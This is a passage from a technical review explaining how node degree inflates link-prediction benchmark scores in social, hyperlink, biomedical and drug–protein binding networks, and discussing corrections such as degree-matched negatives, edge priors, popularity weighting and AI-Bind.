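On the standard test, a predictor that uses only node degrees scores far higher than one that uses only the true communities. Adding the communities to degree raises the AUC by just 0.02, a gain that could easily go unnoticed in a benchmark. On the matched test, adding degree to the communities makes the predictor worse.

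Aiyappa and colleagues found the same advantage in practice. Graph neural networks trained on the corrected task detected communities better than those trained on the standard task, which the researchers attribute to less overfitting to degree.

Changing the false pairs does not remove every cause of bias. In *Networked Inequality*, Subramonian, Sagun and Sun (2024) studied how uneven degrees affect link prediction by graph convolutional networks, a common type of graph neural network. They described a bias towards preferential attachment, which could make popular nodes even more popular if a service acts on the predictions. *Mini-Batch Class Composition Bias in Link Prediction* (2026) deals with a separate problem, the mix of true and false pairs in the small batches that a model processes during training.

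### An improvement that reversed

Zhang and Zhao repeated the degree-corrected test on eight networks with 105 to 7,066 nodes. Their own method builds on simple scores that count the neighbours two nodes share. One of these, resource allocation, gives less weight to shared neighbours with many edges. They multiply each score by a factor that grows with the two nodes' importance, measured by an index called DomiRank. Pairs with no shared neighbours get a small score based on importance alone.

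They used the same hidden edges and the same scoring formulas throughout and changed only the false pairs. The average AUCs were:

| Method | All unlinked pairs | Random unlinked pairs | Degree-matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of degrees | 0.7736 | 0.7725 | 0.5078 |
| Resource allocation | 0.9215 | 0.9218 | 0.8534 |
| Resource allocation plus node importance | 0.9257 | 0.9256 | 0.8419 |

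Adding importance improved all seven scores by 0.001 to 0.009 when they were tested against all unlinked pairs, but made six of the seven worse against matched pairs. Resource allocation with importance added did worse than the plain version on every network. In the two-community example, adding degree also helps on one test and hurts on the other.

Zhang and Zhao attribute the reversal to pairs with no shared neighbours. Among all unlinked pairs, raising the scores of important nodes helps separate true pairs from false ones, but it no longer helps once the false pairs are as well connected as the true ones.

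Plain resource allocation also lost about 0.07, even though it never uses the two nodes' degrees directly. Nodes with many neighbours share more of them by chance, so counting shared neighbours partly measures degree. But an AUC of 0.85 on matched pairs is far above guessing, so most of what the method detects isn't degree.

Their results also give some independent support to the claim that the corrected test is closer to what users need. They took as many of the highest-scoring pairs as there were hidden edges and checked how many of those pairs were real hidden edges. By this measure, adding importance to resource allocation made it slightly worse on seven of the eight networks. The corrected test also showed no benefit from the addition, while the standard AUC showed an improvement.

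### A hyperlink graph dominated by directories

Novák, Rečka and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme case in *Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs*. They studied 383 sites on Tor, a network that hides where websites are hosted, and the 2,067 links between them. About three quarters of the sites had no outgoing links to other sites in the sample. Two groups of directories, 55 sites in total, produced 94.8% of the links.

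In a graph like this, a random false pair usually starts at a site that links to nothing. Scoring each pair by the number of links leaving the source times the number arriving at the target gave an AUC of 0.976. The degree correction, adapted to directed links, reduced this to 0.665. Novák and colleagues then used stricter matching. For each true link, they kept the source and replaced the target with a site that the source did not link to and that had as close as possible to the same number of incoming links. The AUC fell to 0.550.

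The ordinary correction left a noticeable difference between the sources of true and false pairs. A likely reason is that the busiest directories already link to so many sites that few unlinked ones remain. When Novák and colleagues chose false pairs for training, some sources ran out of unlinked targets, so they had to fill about 13% of the false pairs another way.

Choosing harder false pairs is not enough to stop degree from predicting links. *Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* (2023) had already criticised random false pairs as unrealistically easy and proposed HeaRT, which uses several heuristics to choose harder pairs that share a node with a true pair. Novák and colleagues chose their own hard pairs by graph structure or site content. The product of degrees did even better on these than on random pairs, with AUCs of 0.985 and 0.989. These pairs differed from HeaRT's,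 but the result is a reason to run a degree-only baseline on any set of supposedly hard examples.

The matched test also showed large differences between learned models. A logistic regression that combined graph and content features scored 0.967 with random false pairs, slightly below the product of degrees. It scored 0.672 when trained and tested on matched pairs. Two graph autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reconstruct a graph's edges, scored about 0.90 on the matched pairs, so models could learn a lot besides degree. The best small quantum classifier, using four compressed features, scored 0.549, about the same as degree alone.

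This was a single crawl of an unusual network, and the crawler found pages by following links, which probably made the directories more prominent. The drop from 0.976 to 0.550 shows how much degree can contribute to a score, but it is not typical.

### Whether matching changes the question

Degree does help to predict real links, so the standard test is accurate if the task is to separate hidden edges from all unlinked pairs. In Zhang and Zhao's experiment, a random sample of unlinked pairs gave almost exactly the same AUCs as the full set. Aiyappa and colleagues object that the test gives high scores to methods that rely on degree, but this "implicit bias" is not a sampling error in the sense of misestimating the AUC over all unlinked pairs.

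The standard test measures how well a method separates edges from typical unlinked pairs, while the matched test measures how well it separates them from unlinked pairs that are about equally well connected. A company planning server capacity might reasonably want the standard test, because it needs to know where activity will be. Someone choosing a friend for Finn needs something closer to the matched test.

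*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) gives an example where the choice of population changes which model ranks first. The WN18RR benchmark tests whether models can complete facts from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and records how the groups relate. WN18RR includes 41,105 of the 112,199 groups that its relations cover. The missing groups are less connected, with a median degree of 2 compared with 4 for the included groups, and about half of the missing groups have only one edge.

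Li trained the models on the wider data and changed only which groups they had to rank as possible answers. DistMult's AUC was 0.0057 higher than ConvE's with the benchmark's candidates, but 0.0104 lower with all candidates. When Li reweighted the groups missing from the benchmark to match the degree profile of the included ones, DistMult led by 0.0034, too little to rule out a tie.

Which model was better depended on how well connected the candidates were. This was the only reversal in 15 comparisons, and the intervals were not corrected for multiple comparisons, so it is weak evidence that such reversals are common. But it shows that matching by degree is also a choice of population, and not automatically the neutral one.

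The choice of metric had a larger effect. Besides AUC, Li used mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the position of the right answer and so mostly reflects the top of the list. On the benchmark's own candidates, the model with the higher AUC had the lower mean reciprocal rank in 6 of the 15 comparisons. TransE had the highest AUC but the lowest mean reciprocal rank of the learned models. Realism is therefore a weak argument for the standard AUC if users will only see the top few results.

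Degree matching makes the false pairs as well connected as the true ones, but the true pairs still come mostly from well-connected nodes. The corrected test therefore provides little information about performance on new nodes with one or two edges. According to Zhang and Zhao, Wang and Derr found in 2022 that link-prediction performance differs systematically between nodes of different degrees, so a method could have a good average score and still perform poorly on the least connected nodes.

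It would be sensible to report both the standard test and the matched one, with a degree-only baseline on each. In Zhang and Zhao's experiment, their version of resource allocation beat degree alone by 0.15 on the standard test and by 0.33 on the matched one, but its small lead over plain resource allocation disappeared on the matched test. Researchers working on biomedical networks have also developed baselines that shuffle the edges, and metrics that give popular nodes less weight.

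### How the benchmark can mislead a field

Researchers who choose methods by their benchmark scores use AUC as a proxy for the ability to tell which particular nodes belong together. Part of the problem is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high proxy score also selects for the proxy's error. Here, the error comes from the use of degree. Running the standard test on more networks, even ninety, does not average this error out, because degree gives an advantage in every network where degrees are unequal.

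Zhang and Zhao added node importance to the resource allocation index. The change raised the standard AUC through degree but made the method worse at separating equally connected pairs. This is a causal failure under Goodhart's law, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

The evidence for an extremal failure is weaker. Resource allocation did far better than degree in both of Zhang and Zhao's tests, and the results differed only on the small gap between its two versions. We would expect this when a noisy measure has to separate a few strong candidates, even if the relationship between score and ability stays the same at the top.

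In an adversarial failure, researchers would exploit the test for their own ends, such as getting a paper accepted. They could do this because the protocols let them choose the networks, the metric and the false pairs. Zhang and Zhao warn that some protocols risk filtering the false pairs using the same scores being evaluated. When they retested a published method that adds PageRank, a measure of node importance, to simple scores, they could not consistently reproduce the reported gains for six of seven scores, even before correcting for degree. Neither this result nor the others is evidence of deliberate gaming, since an honest researcher could make the same choices.

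Researchers who adopted the corrected test would be optimising a new proxy, and using degree might still raise their scores. On the Tor graph, the product of degrees scored 0.665 after the ordinary correction. A method could therefore still gain from using degree until Novák and colleagues also matched the source of every link.

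## Biomedical networks and knowledge graphs that record what has been studied

Biologists often guess what a gene does from the genes it is connected to, a principle they call guilt by association. If most of a gene's neighbours in a network help to repair DNA, the gene probably does too. Programs that apply this principle do well in tests, but Gillis and Pavlidis (2011) showed in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis* that much of the programs' success comes from how many connections each gene has, regardless of which genes it is connected to.

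### Genes that fit every question

Gillis and Pavlidis took their correct answers from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue that sorts genes into thousands of overlapping groups by function. A prediction program is given some of a group's members and ranks the other genes by how likely they are to belong. Gillis and Pavlidis calculated how well a single ranking could perform if it were used for every group.

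The best fixed ranking sorts genes by a score that Gillis and Pavlidis call multifunctionality. A gene's score is the sum of 1/(n × m) over the groups that contain it, where n is the number of members in a group and m is the number of non-members. This is roughly a count of the gene's functions, with small groups counting for more. The ranking is best because each group's AUC is based on n × m comparisons. Suppose gene g is just below gene h, and the two swap places. The AUC rises by 1/(n × m) for each group that contains g but not h, and falls by 1/(n × m) for each group that contains h but not g. The swap therefore raises the average AUC exactly when g has the higher score.

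This single list had a mean AUC of 0.90. As they point out, the result is circular because they built the list from the answers. But it shows how much a program can gain by ranking the same versatile genes first every time. A program that never sees the answers can gain the same way if versatile genes also have more connections.

In a network of 74,932 interactions between the proteins of 9,180 human genes, ranking genes by degree alone gave a mean AUC of 0.63. GeneMANIA, a strong prediction program that uses the whole network, reached 0.70. Degree therefore achieved about two thirds of GeneMANIA's improvement over guessing, even though GeneMANIA starts by reducing the weight of edges to well-connected genes. The two methods also did well on the same groups, and their scores had a correlation of 0.95.

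The fixed list even ranked candidate genes for Alzheimer's disease with an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for GeneMANIA, and it also scored higher for schizophrenia, Parkinson's disease and autism. Because the list is the same for every disease, it gives a researcher little information about any one of them.

A higher score can also be weaker evidence than a lower one. Gillis and Pavlidis generated 1,000 random networks in which every gene kept its degree, and ran GeneMANIA-style predictions on them. One group of genes had an AUC of 0.67 in the real network, which the random networks almost never matched (p < 0.001). Another had an AUC of 0.78, but about 3.5% of the random networks did at least as well. The second group probably scored higher because its genes had more connections.

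Predictions that rely on degree are often correct. In *Progress and challenges in the computational prediction of gene function using networks*, Pavlidis, Gillis and colleagues (2012) object that these predictions are generic, since a gene with many functions is more likely to have any given function. Confirming such a prediction in the laboratory is therefore poor evidence that the program found a specific link between the gene and the function.

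Removing the effect was difficult. Several ways of processing the data brought the AUC of degree alone close to 0.5, but the best-predicted groups were still those whose genes had unusually many or unusually few functions. Giving every gene the same degree would hide the problem and discard real information. Gillis and Pavlidis instead advise biologists to compare a program's ranking with the fixed list and to distrust the predictions if the two are similar.

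The information that remains after accounting for degree may also be unreliable. Gillis and Pavlidis (2012), in *"Guilt by Association" Is the Exception Rather Than the Rule*, found that information about function typically came from a very small number of edges, whose properties were a poor guide to the rest of the network.

### Degree as a record of attention

The 2011 paper does not settle whether the genes at the top of the list have more functions than others or rank there because of study bias, which can increase both the functions and the connections recorded for a gene.

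One common experiment uses a protein as bait and records which other proteins bind to it. Schaefer, Serrano and Andrade-Navarro (2015), in *Correcting for the study bias associated with protein–protein interaction measurements*, found a correlation of 0.52 between how often researchers had used a protein as bait and its degree, the number of partners recorded for it, in a large database. *Performance Assessment of the Network Reconstruction Approaches on Various Interactomes* compared the logarithm of each protein's degree with the logarithm of the number of publications about it. The correlation was 0.61 in the same database and 0.62 in another, so publications could account statistically for up to 38% of the variation in log-degree. The correlation was weaker in three other databases.

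These correlations do not show which came first, since a protein with many partners may attract papers because it is important in the cell. Systematic screens help separate the two explanations because they test large sets of proteins against each other without first selecting well-studied ones. Zietz, Himmelstein and colleagues (2024), in *The probability of edge existence due to node degree*, cite a 2014 map of human protein interactions by Rolland and colleagues. A gene's degree was closely related to the number of papers mentioning it in networks built from small, targeted experiments, but there was little relationship in the systematic map.

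Yeast data suggest that research attention only partly explains why well-studied proteins have more recorded interactions. *New insights into protein-protein interaction data lead to increased estimates* reports a strong correlation between the number of papers on a protein and its degree in interactions collected from the literature, and a small but significant correlation in systematic screens. According to the paper, there is no apparent reason for a screen to favour well-studied proteins, so these proteins probably do have somewhat more partners.

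### Shuffling a network to isolate degree

Zietz and colleagues shuffle the network to measure how much of a prediction comes from degree. Their method, adapted from an algorithm called XSwap, picks two edges at random and exchanges one end of each. In the network of six friends, it might pick Ana–Ben and Ema–Finn and replace them with Ana–Finn and Ema–Ben. All four people keep the same number of friends. The algorithm rejects a swap that would duplicate an existing friendship or connect someone to themselves. After enough swaps, few of the original edges remain except those that the degrees make hard to avoid.

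Zietz and colleagues repeat this to produce N shuffled networks and count the number m that contain an edge between a given pair of nodes. The edge prior for that pair, m/N, estimates the probability that two nodes with these degrees would be connected if only degree mattered. Pairs with the same degrees are interchangeable in the shuffles, so the researchers pool the counts for such pairs to get better estimates from fewer shuffles.

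There are fifteen ways to arrange the six friends' five friendships without changing how many friends each person has. Ana and Finn are friends in seven of them, and Ben and Carla in one, so if all fifteen are equally likely, the edge priors are 0.47 and 0.07. The first prior is seven times the second, although the product of degrees is only three times as large for Ana and Finn (3) as for Ben and Carla (1).

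Shuffling a large network many times takes a lot of computing, so Zietz and colleagues also give a formula that approximates the edge prior. For a source node with degree u and a target node with degree v in a network with m edges (m now being the network's total), it is

P = uv / √((uv)² + (m − u − v + 1)²)

In a drug–protein network with 10,000 edges, a drug with 50 edges and a protein with 20 have uv = 1,000 and m − u − v + 1 = 9,931, which gives P ≈ 0.10. The simple estimate uv/m also gives 0.10, by assuming that each of the drug's 50 edges has a 20 in 10,000 chance of ending at this protein.

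In a network with 10,000 edges, uv/m is 10 for a drug with 500 edges and a protein with 200, which is impossible for a probability. It is closer to the number of edges we would expect if the same pair could be connected many times. The formula from Zietz and colleagues gives 0.996, so two hubs this large would almost certainly be connected by chance. The result stays below 1 because P equals r/√(1 + r²), where r = uv/(m − u − v + 1). P is close to r when r is small and approaches 1 when r is large. Zietz and colleagues had to treat edges as independent to derive the formula, so it is only an approximation, and it works best for networks with many nodes and relatively few edges.

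The shuffles matter less if the aim is only to rank pairs. The edge prior, the formula and the plain product of degrees ranked pairs almost identically, with AUCs that differed by less than 0.027. The advantage of the edge prior is that it is calibrated, so about 30% of pairs with an edge prior of 0.3 were connected. The product of degrees is therefore enough for a degree-only AUC baseline, but estimating how surprising a particular edge is requires the edge prior or something close to it.

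### High scores that disappear in a systematic screen

Zietz and colleagues tested the edge prior on 20 networks from Hetionet, a collection of biomedical data that links genes, drugs, diseases and other items. Then, for three kinds of network that each existed in two separate versions, they used the degrees in one version to predict the edges in the other.

| Source of the degrees | Edges to predict | AUC of the edge prior |
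|---|---|---|
| Whole network | Same network | At least 0.95 on 17 of 20 networks |
| 70% of the edges | The other 30% | Above 0.9 on 14 of 20 networks |
| Co-authors of preprints before 2018 | New co-authors from 2018 onwards | 0.75 |
| Gene regulation, from the literature | Gene regulation, from systematic experiments | 0.59 |
| Protein interactions, partly from the literature | Protein interactions, from systematic screens | About 0.5 |

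As with the six friends, the degrees in the first row include the edges to be predicted, so this row shows only how closely the degrees alone determine these networks. The second row uses ordinary cross-validation with hidden edges. In the last row, degree is no better than guessing, although the earlier results make it look like an excellent guide to biology.

A preprint lists all of its authors, so the co-author network has no study bias and is a useful comparison. Its degree distribution was similar before and after 2018. Degree lost some accuracy over time but remained useful, so changing to a separate set of edges does not by itself make degree worthless.

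Cross-validation does not detect the problem because the hidden edges come from the same papers as the visible ones. Suppose a protein has 200 recorded partners because many laboratories used it as bait. Hiding 30% of its edges still leaves about 140 visible, and a program that favors the protein for its high degree gets credit for each of the roughly 60 hidden edges it predicts.

The log-normal calculation for link-prediction benchmarks can be extended to show this. Suppose the logarithm of recorded degree is the sum of two independent normal parts, one for real connectivity and one for attention. Its total variance is σ², and attention contributes a share s of it. When the hidden edges come from the same records, their ends have higher attention as well as higher real connectivity, and the AUC of the product of degrees is Φ(σ), as before. A screen that ignores attention finds edges whose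 ends have higher real connectivity but only average attention. The advantage in mean log-degree at each end is then (1 − s)σ² instead of σ², while the spread is unchanged, so

AUC = Φ((1 − s)σ)

With σ = 1.65, cross-validation on the original records gives an AUC of 0.95 whatever the value of s, so it can't be used to determine how much attention contributed. On the screen, the AUC would be 0.95 if attention contributed none of the variance, 0.80 if it contributed half, and 0.57 if it contributed nine tenths.

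An AUC of about 0.5 would mean that almost all the variation in degree came from research attention, which is hard to reconcile with the yeast data. The screens probably contribute to the low score too, because experimental methods have their own degree biases, as Zietz and colleagues note, and a screen that misses some proteins' partners would weaken the relationship further. There were only two comparisons between literature and screens, which is enough to show that a score above 0.9 can fail to carry over, but too few to estimate how often it does.

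The relationship between a protein's degree and the intended quantity depends on how people collected the data, so it can fail for ordinary proteins as well as for hubs. This differs from the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which a proxy fails at very high values, and choosing less extreme candidates would not help. Drug repurposing, the search for new uses for existing drugs, may have the same problem because known treatments are unlikely to be a random sample of all the treatments that would work.

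### A drug-discovery program on a rewired graph

Shuffling can also show how much a method depends on degree. Zietz and colleagues ran five link-prediction methods on STRING, a database of protein associations, and on 100 shuffled versions of it. Degree alone gave an AUC of 0.797. The Adamic/Adar index, which counts shared neighbours and gives less weight to well-connected ones, scored almost as high on the shuffled networks, so it captures nearly all the information in degree. It scored much higher on the real network, so it also captures information beyond degree.

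DeLong, Gadiya and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, applied the same test to a program meant to explain how drugs work. It uses a knowledge graph, a network whose edges are labeled by type of relationship. The graph contains 300 drugs, 9,301 proteins and 86 biological processes, such as inflammation. The program starts at a drug, follows up to four edges, and earns a reward if it ends at a process the drug is known to affect. It earns an additional reward if its path follows a plausible mechanism, in which the drug acts on a protein that either takes part in the process itself or acts through other proteins that do.

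Most of the successful paths did not follow such a mechanism. They went from the drug to a process it affects, then to a second drug that affects the same process, and then to another process that the second drug affects. When DeLong and colleagues rewired the graph without changing any node's degree, the program's usual scores barely changed. They concluded that degree drove most of the predictions.

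A path that goes back and forth between drugs and processes is more likely to end at a process with many edges, because more paths lead there, and this is equally true after rewiring. The graph has 1,622 known links between drugs and processes, an average of 19 per process, so favouring the processes with the most links may be enough to earn the reward quite often. Paths through proteins were much harder to learn because protein–protein edges made up about 90% of the graph.

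DeLong and colleagues reduced the number of protein–protein edges from 86,786 to 10,000, starting with those between the highest-degree proteins. When they repeated the rewiring test on the smaller graph, performance fell sharply, so the program was no longer relying mainly on degree. The program also found the correct mechanism for all 33 drug–process pairs in the test set whose mechanism was already known.

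The remedy had drawbacks. On the usual measure, mean reciprocal rank, the program scored 0.395 on the smaller graph, compared with 0.450 for MINERVA, an older method that gets no reward for plausible mechanisms. When only predictions that followed a mechanism counted, the program scored 0.535 and MINERVA scored 0.137. Trimming also discarded almost nine tenths of the known protein interactions and reduced the test set from roughly 320 drug–process pairs to 90 by dropping pairs no longer connected by a short path. DeLong and colleagues checked that a smaller test set did not by itself raise the scores, but the remaining pairs may have been easier to predict.

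*Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (Nunes, Badreddine and Pesquita, 2025) instead keeps all the edges and gives a higher reward for paths through rarely connected items. It scores an item by −log(d/T), where d is the item's degree and T is the number of facts in the graph. With natural logarithms, an item that appears in 1% of the facts scores 4.6, and one that appears in 0.001% scores 11.5.

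On Hetionet, the full method had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.427, compared with 0.392 without the part of the reward that estimates how informative an item is. Simply penalising an item's degree did not help, giving 0.391. The improvement appeared when similar items were grouped and each group's edges were counted separately for each type of relationship. On a second graph, PrimeKG, this part of the reward made no difference, and on a third it raised the result from 0.244 to 0.278. All of these tests use recorded drug–disease links, so they cannot show whether the method is better at finding treatments that nobody has studied.

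### Weighting predictions by inverse popularity

Researchers can change how they score the predictions instead of changing the graph or the program. In knowledge-graph completion, a fact has three parts, such as "aspirin, treats, headache". The test hides the first or last part, and a model ranks all possible answers. Mean reciprocal rank gives every hidden fact the same weight, so popular items have more influence on the average because they are the right answer more often.

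Moon and Ko (2026), in *How Sharp and Bias-Robust is a Model?*, reduce this influence by giving each prediction the weight

w = 1 / (ε + δ)^β

where δ is the number of training facts that include the missing item, β sets the strength of the correction, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The final score is the weighted average of the scores for the individual predictions. With β = 0, all predictions count equally. With β = 0.8, a prediction whose answer appears in 4 training facts counts about 46 times as much as one whose answer appears in 482.

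An item that appears in ten times as many facts is the hidden answer about ten times as often. With β = 1, each of those predictions gets a tenth of the weight, so the two items have about the same total influence. Raising β from 0 to 1 therefore shifts what the score measures from how well a model does on a typical fact to how well it does on a typical item. A value of 0.8 is much closer to the second measure. Moon and Ko recommend β above 0.4 for people who need facts about unpopular items, but this is a guideline based on their experiments rather than a derivation.

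The correction changed which model came first on WN18RR, the WordNet benchmark. As β went from 0 to 0.8, RotatE rose from last of four models to first, and pLogicNet fell from second to last. But the differences were small. RNNLogic still led RotatE by 0.426 to 0.423 at β = 0.4, and RotatE led by 0.375 to 0.368 at β = 0.8. Each figure is an average of three runs.

A few months later, Moon, Kang and Ko (2026), in *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion*, changed the weight, arguing that a popular item can have unpopular facts. For example, Barack Obama appears in many facts, but few of them concern membership of a sports team. The new weight multiplies two terms of the same form as before, one using the item's share of all appearances in the graph and the other using the share of the item's own facts that have the relationship in question.

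Unless the small constants matter, multiplying the two shares cancels out an item's overall popularity. If an item appears in d of the graph's T facts, and k of those d facts have this relationship, the shares are d/2T and k/d. Their product is k/2T, so the new weight depends only on how often the item occurs with that relationship. A rare fact about a famous gene can therefore receive the same weight as a fact about an obscure gene. This may suit someone filling gaps in an encyclopaedia, but a researcher looking for neglected genes would probably prefer the first weight.

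With the new weight, the results on WN18RR were quite different:

| Model | First paper, β = 0 | First paper, β = 0.8 | Second paper, β = 0 | Second paper, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE | 0.464 | 0.375 | 0.464 | 0.120 |
| TuckER | 0.469 | 0.367 | 0.463 | 0.079 |
| pLogicNet | 0.474 | 0.354 | 0.496 | 0.135 |
| RNNLogic | 0.482 | 0.368 | 0.481 | 0.082 |

pLogicNet came last of the four models at β = 0.8 in the first paper, but first at every value of β in the second. The weight only partly explains this, because pLogicNet's unweighted score also rose from 0.474 to 0.496 between the papers. Even so, someone choosing a model for rare facts would have picked RotatE after reading the first paper and pLogicNet after the second.

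The two papers agree on FB15k-237, a benchmark of general facts. In both, TuckER has the best unweighted score and pLogicNet overtakes it at β = 0.8. A reversal under two different weights is better evidence that the model that led without weighting relies on popular items than a reversal under only one. It would therefore be sensible to report results for several weights and values of β, including β = 0, and to choose those weights and values before seeing which model wins.

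Weighting does not correct for facts that are missing from the graph. Moon and colleagues describe a model that had to name a place in Quebec. The hidden answer was the town of Rosemère, which the model ranked 146th. Ignoring the other answers that the graph lists as correct, as researchers normally do, moved Rosemère up to 9th. Seven of the eight places still above it were also in Quebec, but the graph did not record this. With a complete graph, Rosemère would have ranked 2nd.

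In a biomedical graph, such gaps are probably more common around little-studied genes and diseases, so giving these items more weight may also give more weight to predictions that the test wrongly marks as errors. If a gene has no recorded facts, there is nothing to weight, and testing predictions about it requires new experiments in which researchers choose subjects regardless of how much has been published about them.

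## Binding models that learned degree instead of chemistry

Programs that work from a network of recorded links have little information besides the connections, so their use of degree is unsurprising. Models that predict whether a drug will bind to a protein are given the drug's chemical structure and the protein's amino acid sequence, which largely determine whether the two bind. But Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the generalizability of protein-ligand binding predictions with AI-Bind*, found that a leading model of this kind made almost no use of either. Its predictions depended mainly on how often each drug and protein had bound to anything in the training data.

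This is shortcut learning, in which a model scores well without the intended ability. Suppose a protein binds 18 of the 20 molecules recorded for it. A model that predicts binding for every molecule is right 90% of the time. To gain the remaining ten percentage points, it would have to learn how the other two molecules differ, which is a hard chemical problem. Training therefore favours the easy rule, which also scores well on a test whose pairs come from the same records.

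### The degree ratio

Chatterjee and colleagues studied DeepPurpose, a set of deep-learning models, using data from BindingDB, a public database of binding measurements. Each measured pair is an edge between a molecule and a protein. The edge is positive if the two bind tightly enough to pass a threshold and negative if they do not. An item therefore has a positive degree, k⁺, and a negative degree, k⁻. Its degree ratio is the share of its records that are positive:

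ρ = k⁺ / (k⁺ + k⁻)

For example, the molecule Ripk1-IN-7 had one positive record and two negative ones, a ratio of 0.33.

The training data covered 10,416 molecules and 1,391 proteins. About 92% of the molecules and 52% of the proteins had only positive or only negative records. A model can correctly predict every training record for such a molecule or protein from its identity, without using any information about what it is paired with.

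Proteins and molecules with more records also tended to bind more tightly, so hubs had mostly positive edges. Study bias may contribute, since chemists have good reason to keep testing molecules on a protein known to bind them.

Across proteins, DeepPurpose's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with degree ratio, where 1 would mean that both put the proteins in the same order. A perfect model would also give higher scores to proteins that bind more molecules, so this correlation alone does not prove that the model used a shortcut. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore checked separately how well the model did without the chemistry and without the records.

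### Taking away the chemistry, then the records

A degree-only baseline estimates whether a molecule binds a protein using only their positive and negative degrees, which are the numbers of binding and non-binding pairs recorded for each. It had an AUC of 0.86, the same as DeepPurpose's best architecture.

They also shuffled the structures among the molecules and the sequences among the proteins, while leaving the binding records in place. A model that relied on chemistry should have failed, but DeepPurpose's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.84. A wrong sequence can still identify a protein, as long as it stays with that protein in training and testing.

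Shuffling the inputs leaves the network intact, including which molecule binds which protein. The result therefore shows that the model hardly needed correct chemistry, but not that it used degree. The baseline is better evidence that it did, because it matched the full model without any information about particular partners.

To take away the records, Chatterjee and colleagues tested the model on items that were absent from the training data:

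| Test pairs | AUC of DeepPurpose | AUC of degree alone |
|---|---|---|
| Known molecule, known protein | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Known molecule, new protein | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| New molecule, new protein | 0.61 | 0.50 |

When only the protein is new, the baseline can still score fairly high from the molecule's record. It does no better than chance only when both are new. DeepPurpose scored 0.61, give or take about 0.07, so it had probably learned some chemistry, but not much.

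MolTrans, a rival model that represents molecules by their substructures, scored 0.95 on known pairs but 0.57 when both items were new. Someone choosing between the two models by the usual test would have picked MolTrans and gained nothing for new drugs and proteins. In *Disentangling Node Attributes from Graph Topology for Improved Generalizability in Link Prediction*, Chatterjee, Menichetti and colleagues (2023) found that a model using only degree outscored three leading neural networks on a benchmark of interactions between drugs. It scored 0.99 on the benchmark's own ranking measure, while the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.95.

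The cause seems to be the data rather than any particular architecture. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TAPB*, trained two other drug–protein models and then replaced one of the two inputs with random numbers. Positive pairs still clustered together inside the models when only the drug was replaced. When only the protein was replaced, they scattered almost at random on the BindingDB data, where the proteins' records were far more lopsided than the drugs'.

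Lin and colleagues then retrained one of the models on data in which the drugs had the lopsided records. The clustering now appeared when the drug was real, and it disappeared when they balanced the records of both drugs and proteins. This is good evidence that lopsided records cause the clustering, but they judged the clustering from plots, so the experiment does not measure the size of the effect.

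### AI-Bind

Chatterjee and colleagues proposed a repair, AI-Bind, that changes both the training data and the way the model represents molecules and proteins.

To balance the records, AI-Bind adds pairs that probably do not bind. In the network of positive records, a molecule is one step from each protein it binds. It is three steps from another protein if a second molecule binds both that protein and one that the first molecule binds. Measured binding weakens with distance, and beyond seven steps the average pair counts as non-binding. AI-Bind therefore uses pairs seven steps apart as negatives, and drops any molecule or protein that still has only positive or only negative records.

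The representations come from pre-training on 19.9 million chemical compounds and about 547,000 proteins, without any binding data. The model can therefore learn general features of molecules and proteins from far more examples than the binding records contain.

On the rebalanced data, with both items new, the best version of AI-Bind had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for DeepPurpose, 0.61 for MolTrans and 0.50 for degree alone. DeepPurpose's earlier 0.61 came from a different test set, so the fair comparison is between 0.75 and 0.65. DeepPurpose also used the rebalanced data here, so most of that gap probably comes from AI-Bind's pre-training.

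Chatterjee and colleagues then used AI-Bind to predict which compounds bind to proteins involved in COVID-19, none of which were in its training data. They checked some of the predictions with docking, a simulation of how a molecule fits a protein. Of 84 pairs from the top of the list, 74 passed the threshold for binding. But the threshold was lenient, and at least half of the pairs from the bottom of the list passed it too. The better evidence is that the top pairs bound much more strongly, with a median energy of −7.65 kcal/mol compared with −3.0 for the bottom pairs (more negative is stronger).

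Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026) point out in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction* that it is not clear why using distant pairs helps. A follow-up on protein pairs shows how this approach could bring degree back in. In *Topology-driven negative sampling enhances generalizability in protein–protein interaction prediction*, Chatterjee, Ravandi and colleagues (2025) took the 10 million pairs that a degree-only model rated least likely to interact and kept the roughly 3 million with no three-step path between them. Training on these negatives instead of random ones raised the AUC on new proteins from 0.74 to 0.79.

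However, the test set used the same kind of negatives, so its false pairs mostly joined proteins with few recorded partners. Its true pairs had to appear in at least three experiments, which favours well-studied proteins. A model that identified well-connected protein families from their sequences would score well without learning which proteins bind to each other. Some of the gain from 0.74 to 0.79 may therefore come from degree.

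### Protein pairs and a sum that gives 93%

Reported accuracies are typically 95% to 99% for deep models that use only protein sequences to predict whether two proteins interact. Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024), in *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, doubted these figures. Proteins interact in three dimensions, and predicting even one protein's shape from its sequence was very hard until AlphaFold2, a far larger and more complex model than these.

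They found 32 published methods, only 12 of which had source code available. They retrained six reproducible deep models on seven common datasets and considered three explanations for the high scores. The models might detect features that let two proteins bind, such as matching sites. They might use each protein's degree ratio. Or they might recognise that a test pair resembles a training pair.

A simple sum shows how far the degree ratio could go. In a human dataset called HUANG, 87% of the interacting test pairs involved a protein whose training records were mostly positive. Among the non-interacting pairs, 86% involved one whose records were mostly negative. There are equal numbers of both kinds of pair, so the records point to the right answer 86.5% of the time. If a model gets all of those right and guesses the other 13.5%, its expected accuracy is

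86.5% + 13.5% / 2 = 93.25%

The same sum works for two other human datasets:

| Dataset | Interacting pairs settled by records | Non-interacting pairs settled by records | Accuracy from records and guessing | Median accuracy in published papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUANG | 87% | 86% | 93.25% | 98.43% |
| PAN | 92% | 90% | 95.5% | 96.82% |
| RICHOUX-STRICT | 40% | 51% | 72.75% | 77.29% |

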